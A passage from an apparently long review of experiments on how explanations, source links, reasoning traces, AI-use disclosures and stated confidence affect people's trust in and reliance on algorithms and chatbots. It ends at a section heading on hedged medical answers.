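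The coloured words also suggest that outcome information does not always harm trust. Like the raw grades, they showed users the data behind a particular result, yet they seemed to reassure users who disagreed with the meter. This may be because the colours also revealed part of the procedure, by showing that the system scored writing word by word. It may also be because nothing important depended on the meter, whereas the learners on Coursera needed good grades to earn a certificate.

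Some of the users who lost confidence had good reason to. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the meter scored "thrilled" as very positive. A user whose overall score looked right could learn from the colours that the system ignored context and might easily fail next time. *What Are You Hiding?* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) describes the same 41 people, so the two papers count as one experiment.

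Studies of automated grading have had mixed results. Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems*, found that neither a written explanation nor a statement of the system's accuracy changed students' trust. Trust depended heavily on the difference between the grade students gave themselves and the grade they received. This supports Kizilcec's view that expectations matter, but not the hope that an explanation will restore trust when a grade falls short of them. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, told 81 students how an AI grader worked and how accurate it was, and compared them with 74 students who were not told. The informed students rated the grader as more accurate but were no more willing to let it grade their exams. The researchers did not measure the grades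 students expected, so they could not check whether disappointed students responded differently.

A later experiment compared three levels of transparency. Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, had 97 people without programming experience judge whether an AI had correctly translated questions into database queries. Trust fell during the study in all three groups, but least among those who saw the medium level of explanation, which seems to fit the bell-shaped curve. However, the levels again differed in kind, using confidence scores, displays of which input words had mattered, and step-by-step walkthroughs of the query. The level of transparency also made no obvious difference to how well people told right translations from wrong ones overall. People tended to accept more of the AI's answers with the most detailed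 explanations and fewer with the least detailed.

### Simplified retellings

In the grading experiment, trust fell beyond a certain level of transparency only among learners who had received a worse grade than they expected. People who cite the experiment often leave out this condition, as Zanwar (2023) does in *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process*. Zanwar's own experiment, in which 61 people judged skin lesions with an algorithm's help, compared only two levels of transparency and found no effect on perceived fairness or on confidence in the algorithm.

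WARC's summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kartik Hosanagar and Vivian Jair mentions that the effect depended on disappointing grades. But the advice it quotes from the article is about users in general. It says that users "will not trust black box models" and that they do not need or want very high levels of transparency. The grading experiment doesn't support the first claim, because the group with the highest average trust (4.18) was learners who got roughly the grade they expected and read no explanation.

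## Experiments that explain how a result was produced

Researchers have tested explanations of algorithms that admit students, forecast sales and divide goods, and the effect on trust varied by algorithm. An explanation of a chatbot's answer can trace each claim to its source. The simplest disclosure of this kind is a statement that someone used AI.

### University admissions

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) told 199 people that an algorithm decided who was admitted to a master's programme. The algorithm added up weighted scores for an applicant's attributes, such as test results, and turned the total into one of four decisions, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

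A control group saw only a list of the attributes. Everyone else explored the algorithm through one of four interfaces. The "white-box" interfaces included a bar chart of how the attributes added up to the decision, while the "black-box" interfaces showed only applicants and decisions. In the interactive versions, people could change details such as an applicant's test score and see whether the decision changed, while in the static versions they could only browse fixed examples.

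Participants then took a 12-question quiz on how the algorithm behaved and rated their understanding and trust from 1 to 7. The table shows the control group's averages and how much the other groups' averages differed from them.

| Group | Quiz score | Self-rated understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.46 |
| White-box, interactive | +2.87 | +0.69 | +0.05 |
| Black-box, interactive | +2.31 | +0.64 | +0.24 |
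| White-box, static | +1.34 | +0.30 | +0.24 |
| Black-box, static | +0.55 | +0.28 | +0.02 |

Every interface except the static black-box one clearly improved quiz scores, but none clearly changed trust. People who used the interactive white-box interface answered nearly three more questions correctly than the control group, yet trusted the algorithm almost exactly as much. The experiment found no sign that trust grows with understanding, though with about 40 people in each group, it could have missed a rise in trust of half a point.

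Participants' written comments suggest why. Some were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, even if they thought it reliable. Others wrote that an algorithm can't recognise exceptional cases, or that they would want to argue their case to an admissions officer. These participants objected to letting an algorithm decide at all, so explaining its calculations does not address their objections.

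The participants were not applying to the programme, so none of them had a disappointing result to accept. The experiment therefore could not test procedural justice theory's prediction that explanations help most after a disappointment.

### A method that looks too simple

*The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment that measured how people used an algorithm's advice rather than how they felt about it. The 509 participants looked at ten periods of sales for each of ten products and forecast sales for the next period. They then saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own.

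All participants saw the same algorithmic forecasts but received different explanations. One group learned only that an algorithm had produced the forecasts. Another learned that the algorithm averaged the last ten periods. A third learned that it was a neural network, and received the calculations and an explanation of how such networks work. The advice was good in all three groups because sales varied randomly around a constant level, which made the average the best available forecast.

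The researchers measured reliance as weight on advice:

(initial forecast − final forecast) / (initial forecast − algorithm's forecast).

For example, someone who first forecasts 800, sees the algorithm's 1,000 and settles on 900 has given the advice a weight of 50%.

| What people learned about the method | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Weight on advice | Average error in units |
|---|---|---|---|
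| Nothing | 3.65 | 49.3% | 111 |
| It takes an average | 6.36 | 36.5% | 135 |
| It is a neural network | 4.64 | 55.6% | 107 |

The people who understood the method best used it least and made the worst forecasts. The algorithm's average error was 66 units, so all three groups would have done better by copying its forecasts.

On average, participants thought that averaging was too simple for the task and that a neural network was slightly too complex. The further a method fell below the complexity they thought the task needed, the less weight they gave its advice, but judging it too complex made no clear difference. This part of the evidence is weaker because participants rated the method after making their final forecasts. Someone who had ignored the advice could have justified this by calling the method too simple.

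People may also have felt that they learned nothing new from an average, since they had already looked at the same ten periods of sales. The response to the neural network seems to fit the cue account better, in which the mere presence of an explanation persuades people. Describing the network made people follow the advice more, even though they reported only a moderate understanding of it.

People may want explanations that make them less likely to follow good advice. Haubitz and colleagues asked 450 operations management students about algorithmic advice, and 94.9% wanted to know how the algorithm worked. In an experiment in the same class, students chose which spare parts to stock within a weight limit. The algorithm ranked parts by value per unit of weight and picked from the top until it reached the limit. This method gave the best possible answer in every round. Students who were told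 how the algorithm worked followed its advice less often than students who were not.

### Dividing food among a group

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) had 71 people in 23 small groups use an algorithm on the website Spliddit to divide snacks and drinks. Each person spread points across the items to show how much they wanted them, and the algorithm chose the division. People could take the items home, so the result affected them, though not by much.

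The algorithm maximised the product of the points that people received, which favours balanced outcomes. Suppose one division gives two people 500 points each and another gives them 900 and 200. The algorithm would choose the equal division because its product is higher (250,000 compared with 180,000), even though its total is lower (1,000 points compared with 1,100).

Participants rated the fairness of the result, rather than their trust in the algorithm, from 1 to 7. They did so when they first saw the result, after an explanation, and after trying out other divisions and discussing them as a group. The explanation combined procedural and outcome information by covering the algorithm's method and a table of everyone's points and items. The table below shows the ratings for people's own share, and its last row is a weighted average of the other two.

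| Participants | First rating | After the explanation | After adjustment and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found their share fair at first (44) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Found it less fair at first (27) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Everyone | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |

The explanation seems to have helped dissatisfied people and put off satisfied ones, as the coloured words did in Springer and Whittaker's study, but much of this pattern could have appeared even if the explanation had no effect. People who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time. Lee and colleagues sorted participants by their first rating and had no comparison group that gave a second rating without an explanation, so they couldn't separate this tendency from the explanation's effect. The average rating across all participants avoids this problem, and it hardly changed after the explanation.

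The interviews are better evidence that the explanation changed people's minds in both directions. Some participants had received their favourite item and assumed everyone else had too, until they saw the table. Others had felt sorry for someone with unappealing snacks, then learned that this person had wanted them. Participants said the description of the method alone did not make them see the result as fair.

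Ratings rose most after people had a chance to change the result, although only 22% of the groups changed anything. Some participants tried alternatives and became convinced that no better division existed. This stage always came last and included a friendly discussion, so the chance to make changes may not explain the whole increase. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) offers some evidence that such a chance matters. It reports that explanations made people feel better informed, while a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer.

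Disclosure also made the algorithm harder to criticise. Twelve participants blamed unsatisfactory results on the points that people had entered rather than on the algorithm. In one group, someone wanted to give an item to a person who valued it more, and that person agreed. A third participant then pointed out how much this would lower the giver's score, and the group left the division as it was.

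### Tracing a chatbot's claims to their sources

One description can cover every decision an admissions algorithm makes, but a chatbot may use different documents for each answer. Describing the documents used for an answer can therefore reveal errors in it.

*PaperTrail* tested the effect of more detailed sourcing on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. They edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about missions to Mars, and could question a chatbot about the papers. For one draft, they used an ordinary interface that showed the source passage when they clicked on a highlighted sentence. For the other, they used PaperTrail, which split each answer into separate claims, matched these to evidence in the papers, and listed in red the relevant claims that the answer had left out.

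Average trust in the AI was 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail. The difference was moderate (d = 0.44), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.0 points. The researchers measured reliance by how closely the edited text matched the original draft, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliance was 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

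PaperTrail may have lowered trust by revealing gaps in the answers or by annoying people. Participants found it harder to use, and those who rated an interface as less usable also tended to trust the AI less (correlation above 0.7 for both interfaces). The trust questions were specifically about the AI model, but the researchers acknowledge that participants may not have separated it from the interface.

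People also had practical reasons not to edit more. The researchers suggested spending 20 minutes on each draft, and the system was slow. One participant reported relying on the AI more, and checking it less, because of the time limit. Links to evidence reduce the work of checking an answer, but the user still has to read the evidence.

The reliance measure is also crude because it doesn't distinguish correcting a false claim from rewording a true one. Nobody graded the edited texts, so it is unclear whether PaperTrail helped people fix important errors. Kim and colleagues (2025) looked at wrong answers separately and found that people relied on them less when source links were provided.

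Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, gave 477 people false health information from a chatbot and varied two things: how conversational the chatbot was, and whether people could verify its answer. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes the four verification conditions:

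- no verification option;
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong;
- a button that people could click to check whether evidence supported the answer;
- the same kind of button, which people had to click to continue.

People found false information about ginger and cancer more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human intuition. A conversational style made people less likely to think of the chatbot this way. The extra trust was unjustified because the style contained no evidence about ginger or cancer.

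The warning icon did not lower trust enough to help. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked it. Because people who choose to check may already be more suspicious, requiring everyone to click is a fairer test of the effect of checking.

Since every answer was false, any loss of trust was an improvement. The experiment can't show how the buttons would affect trust in true answers. They might raise it by confirming the answer, or lower it by suggesting that the chatbot needs checking.

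### Admitting to the use of AI

Someone who talks to a chatbot knows that the answer comes from AI, but the reader of a report or a cover letter may not know that AI helped write it. Finding out may change the reader's opinion of the person who sent it.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 5,000 people, on how disclosing AI use affects trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the AI's work, did not prevent the loss of trust. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the users disclosed it themselves.

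In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to three doubts that disclosure raises about a person: whether they are working in the normal way, whether they are committed to the job, and whether the work expresses their own judgement. People can have any of these doubts without having a low opinion of AI. A student could believe that AI grades essays more consistently than the professor and still think less of the professor for not reading the essays.

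*LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Rae, a label saying that the writer had used AI did not change people's trust in the quality of a text, but it made the writer seem less qualified and less hard-working. Trust in a writer can therefore change separately from trust in the text, so Schilke and Reimann's results are weak evidence about whether a chatbot would lose trust by describing how it reached an answer.

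Results from other experiments differ on whether disclosing AI help reduces trust in the person who discloses it. *Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* reports two studies with 1,637 people who played a trust game, in which one player risks money in the hope that another will return some of it. Some players first wrote a message to win the other's trust. AI help with the message made little or no difference to trust, even when the recipient knew about it.

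The use of real money does not explain this result, because disclosing AI involvement reduced actual donations in *AI helps until you say it does* (Niu, Wang and colleagues). Fundraising letters increased donations by similar amounts whether a human or an AI wrote them, but the increase disappeared when the letters disclosed AI involvement, even if the AI had only edited them.

The penalty may depend on whether people value a message for the sincerity or effort behind it. Molnar's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged messages such as an emailed apology, and judged them less favorably when they knew that AI had written them. An apology is worth less if the sender did not write it, but a player in a trust game mainly needs to know whether the money will come back.

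News readers do not react consistently to being told about AI. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* (2026) summarises Lorena Licenji and Julian Hoxha's review of 47 studies. Only ten of the studies isolated the effect of telling readers, and those ten did not consistently find a loss of trust either.

How detailed a disclosure is may matter more than whether there is one. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed version, although about two-thirds of participants said they preferred it. Readers also asked to see an article's source most often after a detailed disclosure, which could be a sign of distrust or a good habit.

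This experiment has the same flaw as the high-transparency condition in the grading study, because the longer text also contained different information. For lightly edited articles, the one-line disclosure said only that AI added a layer to the editing. The detailed version said that AI helped with structure, language and suggestions for fact-checking, so readers may have concluded that it did more of the work. Everyone also read the articles without a disclosure first, so some of the decline could reflect fatigue or growing suspicion.

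Disclosure can also raise trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of research abstracts speculated about AI authorship when they saw no disclosure. Disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstracts seem more trustworthy. Readers still gave the lowest trust ratings to abstracts they knew were written entirely by AI.

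### Assumptions about the procedure

Many of these results would make sense if disclosure lowers trust when the procedure is worse than people had assumed and raises it when the procedure is better. Trust may fall because someone expected a forecasting algorithm to do more than take an average, or expected a friend to write their own apology. A reader who suspects that AI wrote a whole abstract may be reassured to learn that it only edited the text. Trust may have stayed the same in the admissions study because people already assumed that an algorithm would add up test scores and grades. This explanation concerns people's expectations of the procedure, whereas the disappointed learners in Kizilcec's experiment had expected a better result.

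This account is easy to fit to results that are already known. The researchers mostly did not ask people beforehand how they thought a result had come about. A proper test would record people's assumptions first and use them to predict who will lose trust. If the account is right, the penalty for admitting to AI use should shrink as the practice becomes normal. Ober reports that the researchers behind the 13 experiments think it may.

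Haubitz and colleagues gave people only good forecasts, and Liao and Sundar gave people only false answers, so neither experiment shows whether people can use what they learn about a procedure to tell good answers from bad ones.

The forecasting experiment could test this if some products had steadily growing sales. Suppose a product sells 100 units in the first period, 110 in the second, and so on up to 190 in the tenth. The average is 145, but the next figure will probably be about 200. Someone who knows the algorithm takes an average can see why 145 is too low, and can still accept its forecasts for products with stable sales. The explanation made people less accurate in the original experiment, but it could make them more accurate in this one.

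## Experiments that show the AI's reasoning

A chatbot's reasoning, like its list of sources, is specific to each answer, so it could help people spot wrong answers. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, showing the reasoning usually made people accept more of the AI's answers. Whether it also helped them reject wrong ones depended on what the reasoning contained and whether they could check it.

### Watching people use ChatGPT

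Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people think aloud as they each used ChatGPT to answer three questions. One question was whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants could send as many messages as they liked but could not search the web themselves.

Across 48 cases, participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. They were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7 on average) as when they agreed with a right one (5.97).

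Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain its answer step by step or say why it might be wrong. They changed their answer in only three of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. But their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, so the extra explanation mostly made people surer of answers they had already accepted.

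People who caught errors had often seen ChatGPT contradict itself or had opened one of its sources. One participant noticed that ChatGPT first said Tesla's debut car came out in 2008 and later said 2006. The participant then asked about each fact separately and reached the right answer. Another accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle about a Go board until they saw from a source that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong.

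### Explanations compared with sources

Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Every participant saw Theta give four right and four wrong answers, and the researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

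ChatGPT wrote the explanations when the researchers asked it why a particular answer was correct, so its explanations for wrong answers were post-hoc defenses. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy over right and wrong answers.

| What Theta showed | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
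| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with the bare wrong answers more often than with the bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. Some of this agreement was therefore not reliance on Theta, but how much is unknown because participants did not first answer on their own. The differences between the rows are still good evidence about the displays, because the researchers assigned the displays at random.

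Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points when there were no sources and by 6.5 points when there were. Agreement with wrong answers rose by 4.6 and 8.7 points respectively. The 4.6-point increase could easily be chance, but a rough calculation that combines the two wrong-answer results gives an increase of about 7 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 11). Explanations therefore made people accept more right and wrong answers, by broadly similar amounts.

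This may be because participants rated explained answers as almost equally well justified whether they were right or wrong (5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale). Explanations also seemed to satisfy people's curiosity. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65.3% of the wrong answers that came without sources or an explanation, but about 27.6% of those that came with an explanation.

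Sources, by contrast, lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right answers by about 6 when there was no explanation. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the increase for right answers alone was not.

However, 189 of the 308 participants did not open any of the linked sources. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. This difference may partly be due to other differences between people who chose to click and those who didn't. Even participants who opened a source usually answered incorrectly when Theta was wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

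When an explanation was added to the sources, people accepted more right answers but rejected fewer wrong ones. If people kept behaving as they did in this experiment, sources alone would produce higher overall accuracy with an AI that was right less than about 57% of the time, and adding an explanation would produce higher accuracy above that point.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that ChatGPT had produced without being asked to. One response stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

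In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people agreed with 69.7% of the AI's wrong answers when the explanations were contradictory and 83.3% when they were consistent (p = 0.002). They agreed with about 73% of the wrong answers that had no explanation. A smaller fact-checking study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite, also found that inconsistent explanations reduced overreliance.

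The contradictions were all in three questions, so people may have rejected those answers more often for other reasons, such as knowing more about the topic. Showing the same explanation with and without its contradiction would be a fairer test. Even if the effect is entirely real, it is limited, because about seven in ten people accepted an answer that the text beneath it disproved.

### Exam problems that people could not check

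A reasoning trace might expose more errors than a post-hoc explanation. Palod and colleagues tested both using difficult science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants were high school graduates who knew the basics but mostly could not solve the problems.

Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that makes its full trace available, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. These are the results for all five displays, each shown to about 25 people:

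| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Post-hoc argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Someone who could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all would have a difference of zero, and people who saw only the answer came close to zero.

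Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations persuade people to accept answers "regardless of their correctness". This fits the one-sided argument fairly well, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though mostly of right ones. It does not fit the full trace, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The researchers also write that only the arguments for and against led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but in their figures the summary did this too, by smaller margins.

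The study is too small to establish the opposite conclusion, that traces help people tell right from wrong. The statistical tests in its appendix compare each display with the arguments for and against, and none compares the trace with the bare answer. A rough calculation for that comparison gives these results:

| Effect of adding the full trace | Change in acceptance | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
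|---|---|---|
| Right answers | +15 points | 2 to 28 |
| Wrong answers | 0 points | −14 to 14 |

The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, because each person made several judgements. The trace could therefore have raised acceptance of wrong answers by ten points without the study detecting it.

The clearest result is that people who saw the one-sided argument had 1.7 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer, compared with people who saw arguments for and against (p = 0.017). People also judged more answers correctly with arguments for and against than with the answer alone (p = 0.032, reported in the appendix). That result is less secure, because the gain was 7.3 points in a simpler comparison in the same appendix, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

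Some arguments against an answer are not specific to it. In one example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as mishandling a substitution, but no actual mistake in R1's solution. Such objections can be raised against almost any calculation, so they may make people doubt right answers as much as wrong ones.

As in the earlier example of two users, doubting the AI leads to more mistakes when the AI is usually right. If it were right 80% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge about 69% of answers correctly with the full trace and 65% with the arguments for and against. Someone who accepted every answer would judge 80% correctly, though people would probably accept more answers as they noticed how accurate the AI was.

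Participants also said whether each display had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for only 56.5% of the full traces but 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, although a different model had written those arguments after R1 answered.

People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they did not. They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

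### The format people prefer

People may not prefer the reasoning format that best reveals a model's errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed six formats to 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 had answered school maths problems, logic puzzles and factual questions in each format, and the researchers used only those it got right in all six.

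To test whether people could find errors, the researchers inserted one mistake, either a faulty calculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions. Participants had to identify the faulty step or say there was no error. In the table, a false alarm means reporting an error in sound reasoning.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms | Inserted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
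| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by solution (Plan-and-Solve) | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller questions (Least-to-Most) | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, but participants missed over 40% of the errors in it and raised more than twice as many false alarms as they did with plain step-by-step reasoning. They found almost every error in the plain version, which they also rated the easiest to understand and said they would rely on most.

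Some of these differences amount to only a few responses. Plan-and-Solve beat plain reasoning by 13 votes to 11. Each participant searched for errors in only one problem, so each format received at most 50 judgements, divided between sound and faulty solutions. False alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to two and five mistakes out of 26, and Lim and colleagues report no significance tests with these results. The gap between locating 95.5% and 57.1% of errors is harder to attribute to chance, even with only about 20 judgements per format.

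It is less clear that structure made errors harder to locate, since Least-to-Most is also highly structured and people located 90.5% of its errors. Plan-and-Solve may make the source of an error harder to find because it describes each part of the work twice, once in the plan and again in the solution. The results for Least-to-Most are not strictly comparable with those for Plan-and-Solve and plain reasoning, because, of the three, only Least-to-Most had errors inserted into factual questions.

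Unlike most chatbot users, these participants knew they were looking for errors, and they could check many of the errors themselves because they were in arithmetic. The experiment shows that people can use a reasoning trace to find a mistake under those conditions, but not that they would look for one when they simply wanted an answer.

Another approach is to let people change the reasoning. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that turns a long trace into a tree of topics, which users can edit before the AI gives its final response. In a 16-person study, participants reported more control, more awareness of the AI's assumptions and more confidence in their decisions than with a simpler editable display. But the prototype was designed for decisions that involve personal trade-offs and have no single right answer, so greater confidence does not show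 that people decided better.

### Missing steps and a confident tone

Some flaws in an AI's reasoning are much harder to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, each of 800 people saw a picture and description of a moral situation, followed by an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers either left the reasoning sound or introduced one flaw by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

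| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Flawed reasoning lowered trust, but mainly among people who reported an error. Their trust averaged 1.99, while trust among those who missed the flaw averaged 3.12, almost the same as for sound reasoning. Noticing a flaw could not be randomly assigned, so the two groups may also have differed in how suspicious they were to begin with.

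Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to notice a missing step, they have to work out what should have been there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, in which case they were not fooled.

Missing steps are also common in unedited AI reasoning. The researchers examined reasoning from six AI models and classified between 56% and 68% of it as missing a step, depending on the model. Another AI did most of the classification, though two people checked a sample and largely agreed.

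AI checkers, like people, are worse at spotting missing steps than contradictions. When asked to find the same inserted flaws, the six models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of missing steps. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90% but also caused half of the sound reasoning to be flagged. Software that highlights suspicious passages would therefore be most reliable for the flaws that readers already tend to catch.

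The researchers also varied the wording, so that some participants read cautious reasoning (e.g. "might", "perhaps"), some read neutral reasoning and others read confident reasoning (e.g. "definitely", "clear"). Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was cautious, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Average trust hardly changed, staying between 2.56 and 2.70.

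These percentages are too low to cover only flawed reasoning, so they appear to include sound reasoning, which had no errors to report. Confident wording may therefore have made people less suspicious in general rather than worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. But the drop was largest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording did cause people to overlook real flaws.

### Explanations written to persuade

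In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations make people rely more on an AI. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. They saw a table of facts, such as the student's study time and past failures, along with a prediction from GPT-4o that was right about 70% of the time.

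A quarter of the participants saw only the facts and the prediction. The others also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy.

The results did not follow that pattern. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03), but reliance declined with the extremely persuasive version, whose exaggerated language may have put people off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44).

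It may seem odd that people could follow a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. On a question with two possible answers, following a right prediction makes a person right, and following a wrong one makes them wrong. Suppose an explanation raises agreement with right predictions by *a* points and with wrong ones by *b* points. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accuracy changes by

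0.7*a* − 0.3*b*.

If agreement with right predictions and agreement with wrong ones each rose by ten points, accuracy would rise by four. For accuracy to stay the same, agreement with wrong predictions would have to rise more than twice as much as agreement with right ones.

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased people's agreement with the AI's wrong predictions as much as with its right ones, and sometimes more. They show this only in a graph, without a formal test, and the experiment could have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

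People had little chance of using these explanations to catch errors. GPT-4o based its explanations on the same facts that participants could see in the table, and those facts were not enough to tell whether a student would pass. A student who studies for many hours and has never failed a class may still fail this one, so a sensible argument that the student will pass can still lead to the wrong prediction.

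### When reasoning informs and when it only persuades

The account based on how much effort checking takes would explain why people could find a mistake in school arithmetic but gained nothing from an argument about whether a stranger would pass a course. But people don't always check when they can. They left many of the links in Theta's answers unopened.

Readers can also recognize a wrong answer from visible signs of trouble, such as a contradiction. A reasoning trace may preserve more of these signs than an explanation written to defend a finished answer. For example, R1's trace for the integral includes the question "Is that property always valid?" and a check of the rule. The summary leaves out both. If such hesitations are more common before wrong answers, they could help readers spot errors, but none of these experiments tested that. Better models may also contradict themselves less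 often, which would leave readers with fewer clues to the remaining errors.

When an AI argues both sides, it gives the reader an objection they might not have thought of. This helps only if the objections to wrong answers are more convincing than the objections to right ones.

In the earlier example, a chatbot calculates a grant deadline by adding four weeks to the opening date. If the rules generally allow four weeks but give first-time applicants only three, and the chatbot leaves out this exception, the omission is the kind of flaw that people notice least. A link to the rules would help a first-time applicant who opened it and read as far as the exception. An argument against the answer would help if it mentioned the exception, but not if it only warned that deadlines are easy to miscalculate.

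## Experiments that show how sure the AI is

A reader can find an error in a chatbot's reasoning only by following the reasoning. A statement of doubt takes less effort to use. It marks an answer as worth checking but doesn't show what might be wrong. How much it helps depends on which answers include it and how people respond to it.

### Forms of stated doubt

A chatbot could express doubt about the grant deadline in any of these ways:

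| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems that applications close on Friday 12 March." |
| Impersonal hedge | "It's not clear, but it seems that applications close on Friday 12 March." |
| Label | "Low confidence", printed below the answer |
| Percentage | "30% confident", printed below the answer |
| Highlighting | The usual answer, with "12 March" shaded red |

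A first-person hedge suggests the chatbot lacks knowledge, while an impersonal one suggests the facts are unclear. Labels and percentages usually cover the whole answer, but highlighting can show which part is doubtful.

Developers can estimate a model's confidence by asking it for a number, by looking at the probabilities it assigned to the words it chose, or by checking whether it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. These estimates may be inaccurate, and in several of the experiments the researchers themselves decided how unsure the AI would appear.

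### "I'm not sure, but" in medical answers

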